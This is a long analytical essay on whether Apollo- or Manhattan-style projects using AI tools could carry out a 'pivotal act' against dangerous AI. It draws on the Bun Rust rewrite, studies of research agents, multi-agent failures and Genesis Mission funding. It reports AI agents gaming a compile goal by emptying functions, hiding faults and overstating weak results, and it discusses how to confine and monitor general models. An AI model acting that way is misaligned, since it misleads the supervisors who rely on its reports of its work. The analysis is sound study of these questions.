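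A participant told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless and that one person would eventually ignore them and solve the problem alone. Goldhaber and Evans give a more positive account. On one puzzle, for example, three players in turn built on each other's work and got the answer. Before the games, Shah predicted that ten-minute turns would be too short for the harder problems, and thought he would be much more hopeful about half-hour turns.

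A machine doesn't get tired of reading notes, but it can repeat the programmers' other failure. EleutherAI, a group of AI researchers, tried factored cognition with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on arithmetic expressions nested to different depths. The model made more mistakes as the depth increased, and the final answer was right only if every step was. The results are weak evidence about newer models, but small chances of failure add up in any unchecked chain of steps, as they do with Wentworth's subproblems.

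NASA checked its work along the way with inspectors, shaking tables and review boards, which caught many bad parts before they were combined with other bad parts, although they missed the switches in Apollo 13's oxygen tank. The relay had only a test of the final answer, so the experiment is weak evidence against an organisation like Apollo. It is better evidence against a plan in which people give small jobs to narrow tools, discard the context and trust that the results will fit together.

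### Researchers who do not stack

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2023 that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". Researchers stack if four times as many highly skilled people can finish a project in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person with an original approach to alignment starts in a new direction and does little to speed up the others. Support staff and a few like-minded colleagues might make such a researcher about twice as fast. Soares did not consider this unhealthy, because he thought new fields often begin this way.

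In Drexler's terms, these researchers are still inquiring. They don't agree on what a solution would look like, so nobody can write the specification that would let a manager hand out parts of the work. But their evidence is mostly judgement. Soares named no measure of progress, and a field with few people and little money will look scattered whether or not its problem can be divided.

Researchers can sometimes divide the search for an answer even when the answer itself has no parts. Scott Garrabrant, one of Soares's colleagues, was looking for a good way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. He listed properties that such a method should have, found methods with one property or another, and then combined more and more of the properties until a single method, called *logical induction*, had them all. No part of logical induction corresponds to any one of the earlier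 methods. A manager could have given each property to a different researcher, but the results could not have been assembled like the stages of a rocket, and someone would still have had to find a single method with every property.

Groves funded several directions at once to see which worked. Independent alignment researchers could help each other by trying different directions too, since each new one improves the odds that one of them is right. But the Los Alamos scientists could detonate a bomb to find out whether it worked, while alignment researchers would have to recognise success before anyone built the system that could reveal a mistake.

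### Whether a weak pivotal act exists

The argument also needs a task that people could name. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky claimed that no weak pivotal act exists. He argued that a weak AI is as safe as a sponge, and about as useful for preventing a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

He reasons that if people could stop every dangerous AI project without advanced AI, they could do it now. If they cannot, they must be waiting for a system that can work out things they could not. He thinks such a system would not be weak enough for its weakness to make it safe. He also thinks people couldn't make it safe by checking its output, because if they could foresee everything its plan would do, the system would be weaker than they are in that field.

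Researchers in this debate usually illustrate the size of the task with nanotechnology or uploading. A developer with mature nanotechnology might build molecular machines that disable every graphics processor, the usual example of a pivotal task, though Yudkowsky notes that the machines would have to operate in a very complicated open environment. *Uploading* means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Copies of a good researcher could then think many times faster than the original and perhaps solve the alignment problem before anyone built a dangerous AI.

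The history of large projects suggests a reply to Yudkowsky's reasoning. People may be unable to do something because they could never work it out, or because it would take them too long. The first problem would call for a quality superintelligence, but the second may need only a great many bounded calculations. Yudkowsky mentions AlphaFold because critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold is a narrow AI tool, trained on structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and biologists could check its predictions by measuring more. It is nowhere near pivotal, so it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, but it shows that a tool can give people a result they could not have produced in time, without being dangerous.

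Christiano objected in 2022 to the idea of a pivotal act. He thought aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up the opportunities that a hostile system would otherwise exploit to grow. None of these would have to be decisive alone. Critch similarly prefers many acts by many institutions. If they are right, the world needs less from narrow tools than the six-premise argument supposes, and ordinary organisations could contribute. But neither names the single large task that Yudkowsky is asking for.

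His evidence that nobody has found one is also hard to weigh. He says that every known pivotal act is too extreme for polite discussion, and that he chose his example partly so he could truthfully deny advocating it. Someone with a workable plan might well keep quiet about it, so the lack of published candidates is weaker evidence than it looks. But people who rely on an unpublished plan can hardly expect others to believe in it.

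### Sorting the candidates

How closely a candidate task resembles the two programs depends partly on whether people know the theory that governs it and whether they could survive a failure and try again.

Both programs could survive most of their failures. NASA lost three astronauts in the Apollo 1 fire and still reached the Moon. Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun and built another weapon. But the bomb project faced one possible failure that nobody could have survived. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen. Nobody could test this safely. Bethe calculated that it would not happen, and later calculations agreed.

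Theory was good enough in that case, but the same laboratory's calculations were badly wrong in 1954. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The correct prediction about the atmosphere should therefore not much reassure an organisation that must succeed the first time.

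Here is one way to sort the proposed tasks, along with a less dramatic task, building chips and data centres that inspectors could monitor under an international agreement.

| Task | Do people know the governing theory? | Could they survive a failure? | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres that inspectors can monitor | Yes, for the most part | Probably, if they catch the cheating in time | Apollo |
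| Molecular manufacturing | The basic physics, but they cannot calculate most of what they need | Yes in a laboratory, perhaps not if self-copying machines escaped | Part Apollo, part Manhattan Project |
| Machines that disable every graphics processor | Less than for molecular manufacturing, since opponents would respond | They might get only one attempt | Neither |
| Uploading | No | Yes for humanity, though a faulty copy might suffer | Manhattan Project |
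| Aligning a superhuman AI | No | Perhaps not | Neither |

Molecular manufacturing is the hardest case to judge. Drexler has argued for decades that its basic principles lie within known physics and that the remaining work is mostly design. The chemist Richard Smalley, debating him publicly in 2003, denied that machines could position atoms as Drexler proposed. Drexler's account of design suggests that an organisation could divide the work, but if Smalley was right, neither an organisation nor a superhuman designer could build the machines.

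Uploading is harder than it looks to divide among teams that scan the tissue, trace the connections and write the simulation, because nobody knows which details of a brain the scan has to capture. Biologists published a wiring map of a tiny worm's 302 nerve cells in 1986, but for decades nobody could reproduce the worm's behaviour from the map alone. A manager who set up the teams today would be in Groves's position, ordering machines before anyone knew what they had to measure.

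The consequences of failure also depend on who does the work. If a superhuman designer invented the molecular machines, people might not be able to recover from its first serious mistake or deception, whereas most mistakes made by people using narrow tools would show up as failed laboratory experiments. This is the best reason to prefer the organisation, even if it is slower. The advantage disappears when the finished machines are put to use. As Yudkowsky points out, nobody would get a thousand attempts at disabling the world's processors, because people would notice the first.

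Monitored chips come closest to Apollo, since engineers can say what each part must do before they build it and can fix the parts that fail. But they would end the dangerous period only if governments agreed to the inspections and acted on the results, whereas landing on the Moon required no such agreement.

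## Whether narrow AI systems can take the specialists' places

Even for monitored chips, the task closest to Apollo, the argument holds only if AI tools can do the specialists' share of the work and people can combine and check the results. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from software, where AI has changed engineers' work the most.

### Translating a working program

Bun runs software written in JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works for Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. The language Rust automatically rejects many such mistakes.

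Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how copies of Claude translated the whole program in 11 days in May, using about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

He began by discussing with Claude for three hours how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, which produced a written guide. He then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. The work ran through about 50 *workflows*, loops that hand jobs to AI agents (copies of the model that can edit files and run commands). Typically one agent did a job, two others looked for mistakes in the result, and a fourth corrected them. Up to 64 agents worked at once. The reviewing agents saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, because Sumner thinks that an AI agent, like a human programmer, is biased towards approving its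 own code.

Bun's programmers had already written a large set of tests in a third language, so the tests worked unchanged on the Rust version. They made 1.39 million separate checks on one operating system. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new version only when every test passed on all six platforms, and he made sure the tests were really running.

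The change added about a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read them, more than a year of full-time work. Sumner read many of them beside the original, and otherwise checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. Without the tests, this would have been weak evidence that the program worked. The tests showed him which pieces were right, as the clicking dials did for Simon's thief.

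They did not cover everything. Sumner counts 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. In one, an agent had set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment marking the figure as a placeholder until a later phase. Nobody replaced it, and some users' projects grew large enough to crash the program.

Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. He is describing his employer's product, so his judgement of the result deserves some caution. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his own computer and found 563 Rust file names in it, which suggests that the rewritten Bun is running on many machines.

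This is good evidence that AI agents can do specialists' assigned work when the requirements are settled and failures are easy to detect. The old version of Bun defined nearly everything the new one had to do, whereas Grumman's engineers had no working lunar module to start from.

### Work without a finished answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

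The agents did all the engineering without human help, and both papers failed. The authors gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they tested these on small datasets, picked by hand or made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent.

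The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Two papers are also a tiny sample, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models. But when they reran one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different supporting software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

The difference between this and the Bun project resembles Drexler's distinction between design and inquiry. Sumner's agents worked towards a result that people could recognise, while these agents had to decide what would count as a good answer.

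Engineers who build physical systems report a similar division of labour. Hill and Nicoli, who run NASA's program for modernising engineering tools, give their rule in *Human-Centric Digital Engineering* as "AI suggests, humans decide". Language models saved months of work by drafting operating procedures for new computer systems. Staff remained responsible for checking the drafts.

Hill and Nicoli also give figures for a bracket that had to be light and not resonate with the vibrations of a launch. A sheet-metal version weighed about 13 grams, but its natural frequency was 157 hertz, half the target. A conventionally machined one weighed 36 grams and reached 478 hertz. Software that searches for efficient shapes produced one that weighed 9.5 grams and reached 513 hertz. A fourth version, designed with machining in mind, weighed about 14 grams and reached 567 hertz. The software does one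 bounded calculation very well, but engineers still had to choose the loads, the target and the method of manufacture.

*A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), finds AI useful for analysing large data sets, turning sketches into formal models and checking the quality of requirements. AI has worked less well for writing requirements or proposing designs. Its drafts often lack context, and correcting them takes more expertise. The contributors expect these tasks to change soon, as programming did, but doubt that anyone will fully automate the workflows, because a new system depends on what people value.

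### What specialists supplied besides their output

Specialists who worked on Apollo or the Manhattan Project did more than produce drawings or measurements. Some of their extra work was not in any job description, so a manager who replaced each of them with a tool that produced only the assigned output could lose that work without noticing.

Segrè was only visiting Oak Ridge when he asked about the uranium solution. A tool confined to its own inputs could not do the same, but a more general model can sometimes notice a fault in somebody else's work. One of Sumner's reviewing agents found that new code gave an outside library a piece of memory to use later, although Rust would release that memory immediately. The fault was at an interface, and the code had compiled without errors. Still, the agent had been told to look for faults and had been shown the relevant change. Kirgis's agents also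 received AI reviews of their papers. The reviews raised many of the problems that Kirgis and colleagues later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings.

Specialists also talked to people in other teams where no known interface required it, as some of the jet engine's designers did. AI agents can exchange messages far faster than people, but they often coordinate badly. Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of agent teams at work in seven software frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) groups these under three headings: the instructions and roles people gave the agents, the handoffs between agents, and the checking of the joint result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same categories and puts withholding information from another agent at 0.8 per cent and failing to ask for clarification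 at 6.8 per cent. If that pattern is typical, agents usually pass on what they have but often carry on when they should ask.

Newer experiments have found subtler failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of agents that criticised one another's forecasts until the correct minority view disappeared. In another arrangement, each agent passed its work to the next, and the last ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These are single cases, but human committees can fail in similar ways. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that agents share many of the failures of human teams and can be more prone to them.

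Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), concluded that better models will not be enough, because capable people also fail in a badly designed organisation. Sumner's experience supports this. Within two minutes of starting on all the files, his agents were discarding one another's unfinished work, because they shared one copy of the code. He banned the commands responsible and divided the agents among four copies.

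*Tacit skill*, knowledge that people use but have not written down, is harder to replace. DuPont's engineers gave the Hanford reactor extra tubes partly from a habit of distrusting tidy calculations. A model can learn much of this kind of skill from examples, if they exist. Hill and Nicoli worry that when models train on text that other models wrote, common patterns crowd out rare cases. In engineering, people often learned about these through expensive or fatal accidents.

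A specialist also has reasons to report bad news. An engineer at Grumman could lose his reputation if he hid a fault, and he might have met the astronauts. Even so, Phillips found that North American was shipping unfinished hardware. An AI tool has no career to protect, so it has one less motive to hide a fault, but it can still hide one while carrying out a request. When Sumner wanted his agents to get every part of Bun to compile, they began replacing the functions that would not compile with empty ones. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for teams of agents, found that faulty runs often finish without an error signal and that AI judges disagree about what went wrong.

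AI does better than people in other respects. At their fastest, Sumner's agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute. When he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, the empty functions stopped appearing within hours, because one new instruction reached every copy. The record of the agents' 6,778 changes shows what each change altered and when. The Apollo 1 investigators lacked this kind of record, though it is useful only to somebody with time to consult it.

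### When output outgrows review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before the changes join the main program. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

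He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same over those months. Their more cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start. Adoption raised output by about 44 per cent in collections of code begun since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Older code may depend more on knowledge that nobody wrote down, but the difference could also arise because the newer code used more modern technology.

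The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and about half received an approval without comment. Some of those approvals may follow a careful reading, but reviewers who have twice the work and write no more comments are probably reading less.

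Yet the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so perhaps much of the human review had been unnecessary. He and colleagues warn, however, that this measure misses many defects, and interface faults can stay hidden for years, as the one in Apollo 13's oxygen tank did.

Other organisations show the same strain, though AI is not its only cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. A second person reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no detectable use of AI, but less than 30 per cent of the changes from people operating fleets of agents. The share reviewed for those people was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the accepted changes people made with AI received no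 outside review or comment.

### A thousand results a day

To estimate how many people a larger project might need, suppose 1,000 narrow tools each return one result a day, and a reviewer can properly check five a day. Checking every result once would take 200 reviewers. The assumed figures are invented, but they are easy to change.

Suppose the AI systems produce 1,000 results a day and 4 per cent, or 40, are wrong. Suppose also that reviewers could find 30 of these errors by checking each result against its own specification. The other 10 are interface errors, where a result looks correct alone and fails only when combined with a neighbouring part, like the switches in Apollo 13's oxygen tank. If reviewers catch nine-tenths of the first group, they miss 3 of those and all 10 interface errors each day. Over 250 working days, 3,250 errors get through, of which 2,500 are interface errors.

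Catching the interface errors takes integrators who compare results. If each result meets four others, there are 1,000 × 4 / 2 = 2,000 interfaces, because each interface belongs to two results. If each integrator checks five a day, the work takes 400 integrators. If they also catch nine-tenths of the interface errors, one a day gets past them.

A better division of the project reduces the integration work. If each result has an interface with only one other, there are 500 interfaces and the project needs 100 integrators. Interface errors would probably fall too, in this case in proportion to the number of interfaces.

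| Who checks the 1,000 results | People | Errors missed each day |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 40 |
| Reviewers, each result alone | 200 | 13 |
| Reviewers and integrators, four neighbours per result | 600 | 4 |
| Reviewers and integrators, one neighbour per result | 300 | about 3 |

If each result has four neighbours, correcting the 36 errors that the checkers find each day reopens up to 144 interfaces, enough to occupy another 29 integrators. Nine of those errors are interface errors, and somebody may also have to decide which side should change in each. That would be 45 decisions in a five-day week, more than twice as many as Low's board considered at a typical meeting.

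Even so, the tools could save a lot of labour. If a human specialist took five days over each result, the same output would need 5,000 specialists as well as the 600 reviewers and integrators. With the tools, only the 600 are needed, about a ninth of the total. Faster tools would not reduce that number, because every extra result would also need checking.

Comparing pairs would also miss dangers that involve several parts together, as the Apollo 1 fire did. A thousand results contain about 166 million groups of three, too many to inspect, so integrators have to know enough about the machine to guess which groups matter. *The Ineliminable Anchor* likewise argues that checks on each component cannot replace checks on the whole system, because accidents can happen even when every component works as intended.

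Automated tests could reduce the number of people needed much further. If tests reliably cleared 95 per cent of the 3,000 daily checks in the four-neighbour case, 150 would remain, enough work for 30 people. Sumner managed with one supervisor because his tests were better still. A project without such tests could use AI reviewers, as the company that He and colleagues studied did, but AI components may share errors or coordinate without being asked to, which separate contractors rarely do.

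People could plausibly combine and check the results of narrow AI systems if the design has few interfaces and good tests. This is doubtful when most of the errors are in how the parts work together and only people can find them.

### Whether the tools would still be narrow

Everything extra that specialists supplied depends on broad knowledge. A tool needs information about a neighbouring part to predict that the part will fail, and it has to detect that its instructions make no sense in the wider project before it can ask a useful question. A tool that could do all this for a guidance system would be close to a general engineer.

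The evidence from 2026 shows the same problem. The Claude model that translated Bun and the models that Kirgis and colleagues tested are general systems that can do many other kinds of work. NASA's software for shaping brackets is narrow, but it doesn't replace the engineer. So tools that could replace the specialists may no longer be limited enough to be safe.

The best reply is that a job can be narrow even if the worker is not. A chemist at Los Alamos could have learned to do many other things, and was a specialist because of the work the laboratory assigned and allowed. Each of Sumner's agents likewise worked on a small piece of the translation, with rules about which commands it could run. Sumner decided to translate the program and keep its old structure, and decided when the translation was ready. On this view, a narrow AI tool is a system that people confine to one kind of work, even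 if it could do others.

Even the coordinating role might need less knowledge than it seems to. Drexler argues in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that a coordinating model has to choose the right questions more than it has to have the answers, so developers could filter what it learns and give it selective access to outside resources. He also warns that such a model could direct enormous AI resources while having little capability of its own. That risk is a reason to keep people in the integrators' jobs, even if that means paying several hundred salaries.

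The reply saves the argument but gives up the idea of a weak pivotal act, because the AI is no longer too limited to be dangerous. A general model in a narrow job is safe only while the limits on the job hold, so people have to test those limits as well as the work. Sumner's agents broke no rule when they emptied the functions, since nobody had yet told them not to. He could not rely on instructions for Bun's most demanding tests, so he used the operating system to cap memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. This shows how much a supervisor may discover only after the work has begun, though it doesn't suggest that the agents were working against him.

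Confining a general model to small jobs is still easier than trusting one superhuman designer with the whole plan, especially for work like the Bun translation, where errors are easy to spot.

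## Time, money and authority

Even if narrow tools can do the specialists' work and people can check it, somebody still has to pay for the project, obtain what it needs and finish before a rival builds the dangerous system. The US government gave both Apollo and the Manhattan Project authority as well as money.

### What the programs cost

In 2009, some members of Congress wanted an energy programme as large as the ones that built the atomic bomb and landed people on the Moon. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compared those two programmes with federal energy research and development.

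| Program | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Years of funding | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $22 billion | 5 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | $98 billion | 14 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

At their peaks, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took 0.4 per cent of American GDP. Apollo took a larger share of the federal budget only because federal spending was about 18 per cent of GDP in 1966, compared with about 40 per cent during the war. In an American economy of about $30 trillion, 0.4 per cent would be $120 billion a year.

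The first estimate for the bomb was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much. Some of the extra money bought speed, because Groves was paying for several routes to the bomb at once. Richard Nelson, one of the RAND economists Lenfle discusses, wrote in 1959 that when time is not very important, managers should do more background research before they develop anything.

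Apollo cost $19.4 billion in the dollars of the time, close to the $20 billion that James Webb, NASA's head, had suggested at the start. By a well-known account, Webb had roughly doubled his staff's estimate. He could budget this accurately because his engineers knew what they had to build. Anyone funding a project whose science is unsettled should expect something closer to Groves's experience on the Manhattan Project.

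### Priority and legal powers

Groves also needed materials that other wartime factories wanted. Within days of taking charge, he persuaded the War Production Board to let him use its AAA rating, which put his orders ahead of almost everyone else's. Copper was still too scarce for the magnets at Oak Ridge, so the project borrowed over 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury. The Army took the land at Hanford and gave some residents about a month to leave. It also sent drafted soldiers with technical training to the laboratories. The project's priority helped bring construction workers to Hanford, but many of them left.

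Kennedy gave Apollo the highest national priority, called DX, in April 1962. The rating requires suppliers to fill the government's order before their other customers', under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is still in force. NASA had a firm legal basis in the 1958 act that created it, and Congress approved its funding every year. Groves worked under orders from the president and under emergency laws that let the Army place contracts without the usual competition.

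These powers applied inside the United States, mostly to companies that were willing to do the work. The United States needed nobody else's permission to land on the Moon, and the Army used the bomb in a declared war. Someone who wanted to disable every graphics processor in the world would have to act against people in other countries without their consent, which no priority rating authorises.

### Racing against AI

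Roosevelt gave the bomb tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December. The Trinity test came three and a half years after the first decision and about two and a half after the second. The Moon landing came a little over eight years after Kennedy's speech. Both programs drew on earlier work, so a project that started from nothing would have taken longer.

AI can change a great deal in that time. In EleutherAI's experiment, GPT-3, a model from 2020, made mistakes on nested arithmetic that might take a person a minute. In May 2026 copies of Claude translated Bun, a job Sumner thought would take three engineers a year, or about 6,000 hours. That is 360,000 times as long as a minute, so the length of the job doubled roughly every four months. The comparison favours the newer models, because Bun had excellent tests and a human supervisor, and two data points are too few to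 establish a trend. But if the rate held, the jobs would be about 500 times as long by the end of a three-year program and 17 million times as long after eight years. If doubling took a year instead, they would be 8 and 256 times as long.

The larger numbers should not be taken literally, but even the smallest implies that a team planning an Apollo-length project around today's rivals would be planning for the wrong ones.

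Better AI would also speed up the project itself. Fermilab, a physics laboratory, is leading an effort to cut some chip design from months to minutes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). Even if it succeeds, a factory will still need months to make the chips.

If a project needs four years of design and four of building and testing, and AI makes the design ten times faster, the project takes 4.4 years instead of eight. A rival developing a dangerous AI may also have eight years of work ahead, but if nine-tenths of it is software, the same tools cut it to about a year and a half. The rival may also have to wait for chips and power, so the difference could be smaller. Still, the tools save more time on projects with less to build. People who need factories for a pivotal task therefore have to start well before the danger is close, or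 choose a task that buys time early, such as an agreement to inspect existing data centres.

The Manhattan Project's leaders raced to build a bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had concluded that Germany was nowhere near having one, and Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test. The work went on, with Japan as the target. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. A large organisation racing towards a pivotal act could likewise carry on after losing its reason for acting.

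### One institution or many

Critch, who objects to any single pivotal act, separates the result from the way people reach it. His example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on the world, that would be a pivotal act, but if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it in their own territory, that would be what he calls a *pivotal process*.

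Critch gives two main reasons for preferring the process. People can introduce it piece by piece, so the whole world doesn't change at once. It also causes less alarm. A laboratory known to be planning to destroy other people's processors would frighten its competitors into rushing to act first. The laboratory would have to hire people willing to break property laws and cross borders, and its own managers would have reason to fear them.

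Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer, and what would happen to a country that refused. Another commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Critch's post argued that extra steps make a careful project less likely to cause a disaster itself, but could make a disaster more likely overall if they slow that project down while careless ones continue. A third commenter traced the disagreement to how likely people think disaster is by default, since someone who is nearly certain of it will accept a drastic gamble that a more hopeful person would refuse.

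Even an effort as large as Apollo would be a pivotal act in Critch's sense, because NASA shared the work with companies but kept control. If Grumman had refused to build the lunar module, NASA could have hired another company, whereas a country that refuses to join a pivotal process keeps its computers out of it.

Europa I is closer to a process, since each government controlled its own stage, and the rocket kept failing. But its stages were useless apart, and a process has a better chance if each contribution is useful on its own, as a more secure national network would be. The International Space Station is a more encouraging case. Its partner agencies kept control of their own modules and left the overall integration to NASA. But its first module reached orbit nearly fifteen years after President Reagan proposed the station in 1984, which would be a long wait in a race.

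Several companies could afford such an effort. Apollo cost an average of $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, perhaps $11 billion now, and the largest technology companies earn several times that in annual profit. But a company cannot take land, make every supplier serve it first or legally interfere with a competitor. DuPont ran Hanford under the Army's protection for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and gave up the patents. A company could build and sell monitored chips, but it would need a government to make anyone else use them.

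### Secrecy

The Manhattan Project's secrecy limited oversight by Congress but did not keep out Soviet spies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 their leaders gave the project something close to a blank cheque without knowing much about it. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. When he hinted to Stalin that July that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about it from his spies.

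At least three people at Los Alamos passed information to the Soviet Union: the physicists Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and the machinist David Greenglass. In August 1949 the Soviets tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. American analysts had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. Soviet physicists could have built one without help, but historians usually credit the spies with saving them a year or two.

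Three spies among roughly 2,000 people is 1.5 in every thousand. At that rate, a group of 2,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no spy (0.9985²⁰⁰⁰), and a group of 100 has about an 86 per cent chance. Narrow AI tools could therefore make a secret project easier to protect, because fewer people would need to know its purpose. But with these tools, an intruder might steal the whole project's instructions and results from one computer system.

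NASA made Apollo's goal and deadline public and let television cameras show its launches. It could be this open because the Soviets' only possible response to its rocket was to build a better one. The Soviet government approved its own landing program only in 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech, and never landed anyone on the Moon.

People trying to stop a rival are in a different position. If they announced a plan to disable his processors, he could hide them or act first. If they kept the plan secret and it leaked, the leak would set off the panic that Critch describes, and by then nobody outside would have checked whether the plan was sound. People building an inspection system need openness, because governments will not admit inspectors without knowing what they measure. This is another reason to prefer monitored chips to the more dramatic tasks.

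The American government is worried about spies again. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department set up a task force in November 2026 to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 to speed up science with AI. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Energy Secretary Chris Wright also mentioned Apollo in the Department of Energy's announcement.

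The order gave Wright 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate a shared platform of computers, data and AI models on at least one of them. It also made the work subject to funding from Congress. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. He wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade, and says the country spends a trillion dollars a year on that research.

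FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion by late November 2026. Companies had promised another $2.5 billion, including computing and access to models. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered about $468 million for Genesis work. That is less than 0.01 per cent of annual federal spending, which is about $7 trillion. Apollo's peak share was about 300 times larger. Gil told Axios, in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), that the mission also needs its own law if it is to outlast political changes. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) recounts that he has denied reports that his office is diverting other research money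 to the mission.

The mission's organisation does not much resemble either program. The department received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. In October it awarded $159 million to 12 of them, about $13 million each. One team is modelling a fusion machine, another is mapping underground heat, and a third is looking for ways to extract rare-earth elements. The teams can share the platform, but their results don't have to fit together, so the mission doesn't need an integrator like Mueller. Unlike DuPont, the teams usually keep the rights to their inventions. Gil and the laboratory directors also declined to define success by any single achievement.

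Genesis looks more like the energy research in the Congressional Research Service's comparison. The Service argued that the bomb and the landing each had one clear goal and one customer, the government, while energy research had several conflicting goals and had to produce things that private buyers wanted. A broad research program can still be worth having, but Genesis will not show whether people can use AI tools to complete one enormous design. Its purpose is also nearly the opposite of a pivotal act, since Trump presented it as part of a race for dominance in AI.

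The administration's defence request for fiscal 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). If Congress approved it and the Pentagon spent it all in one year, that would be more than 0.6 per cent of annual federal spending, not far from the Manhattan Project's peak share. In October 2026 Trump created a four-member Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton (Gulf News, *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*, 2026). Its job is to coordinate Washington's work on AI, whereas Groves had a single weapon to deliver and could order the factories for it.
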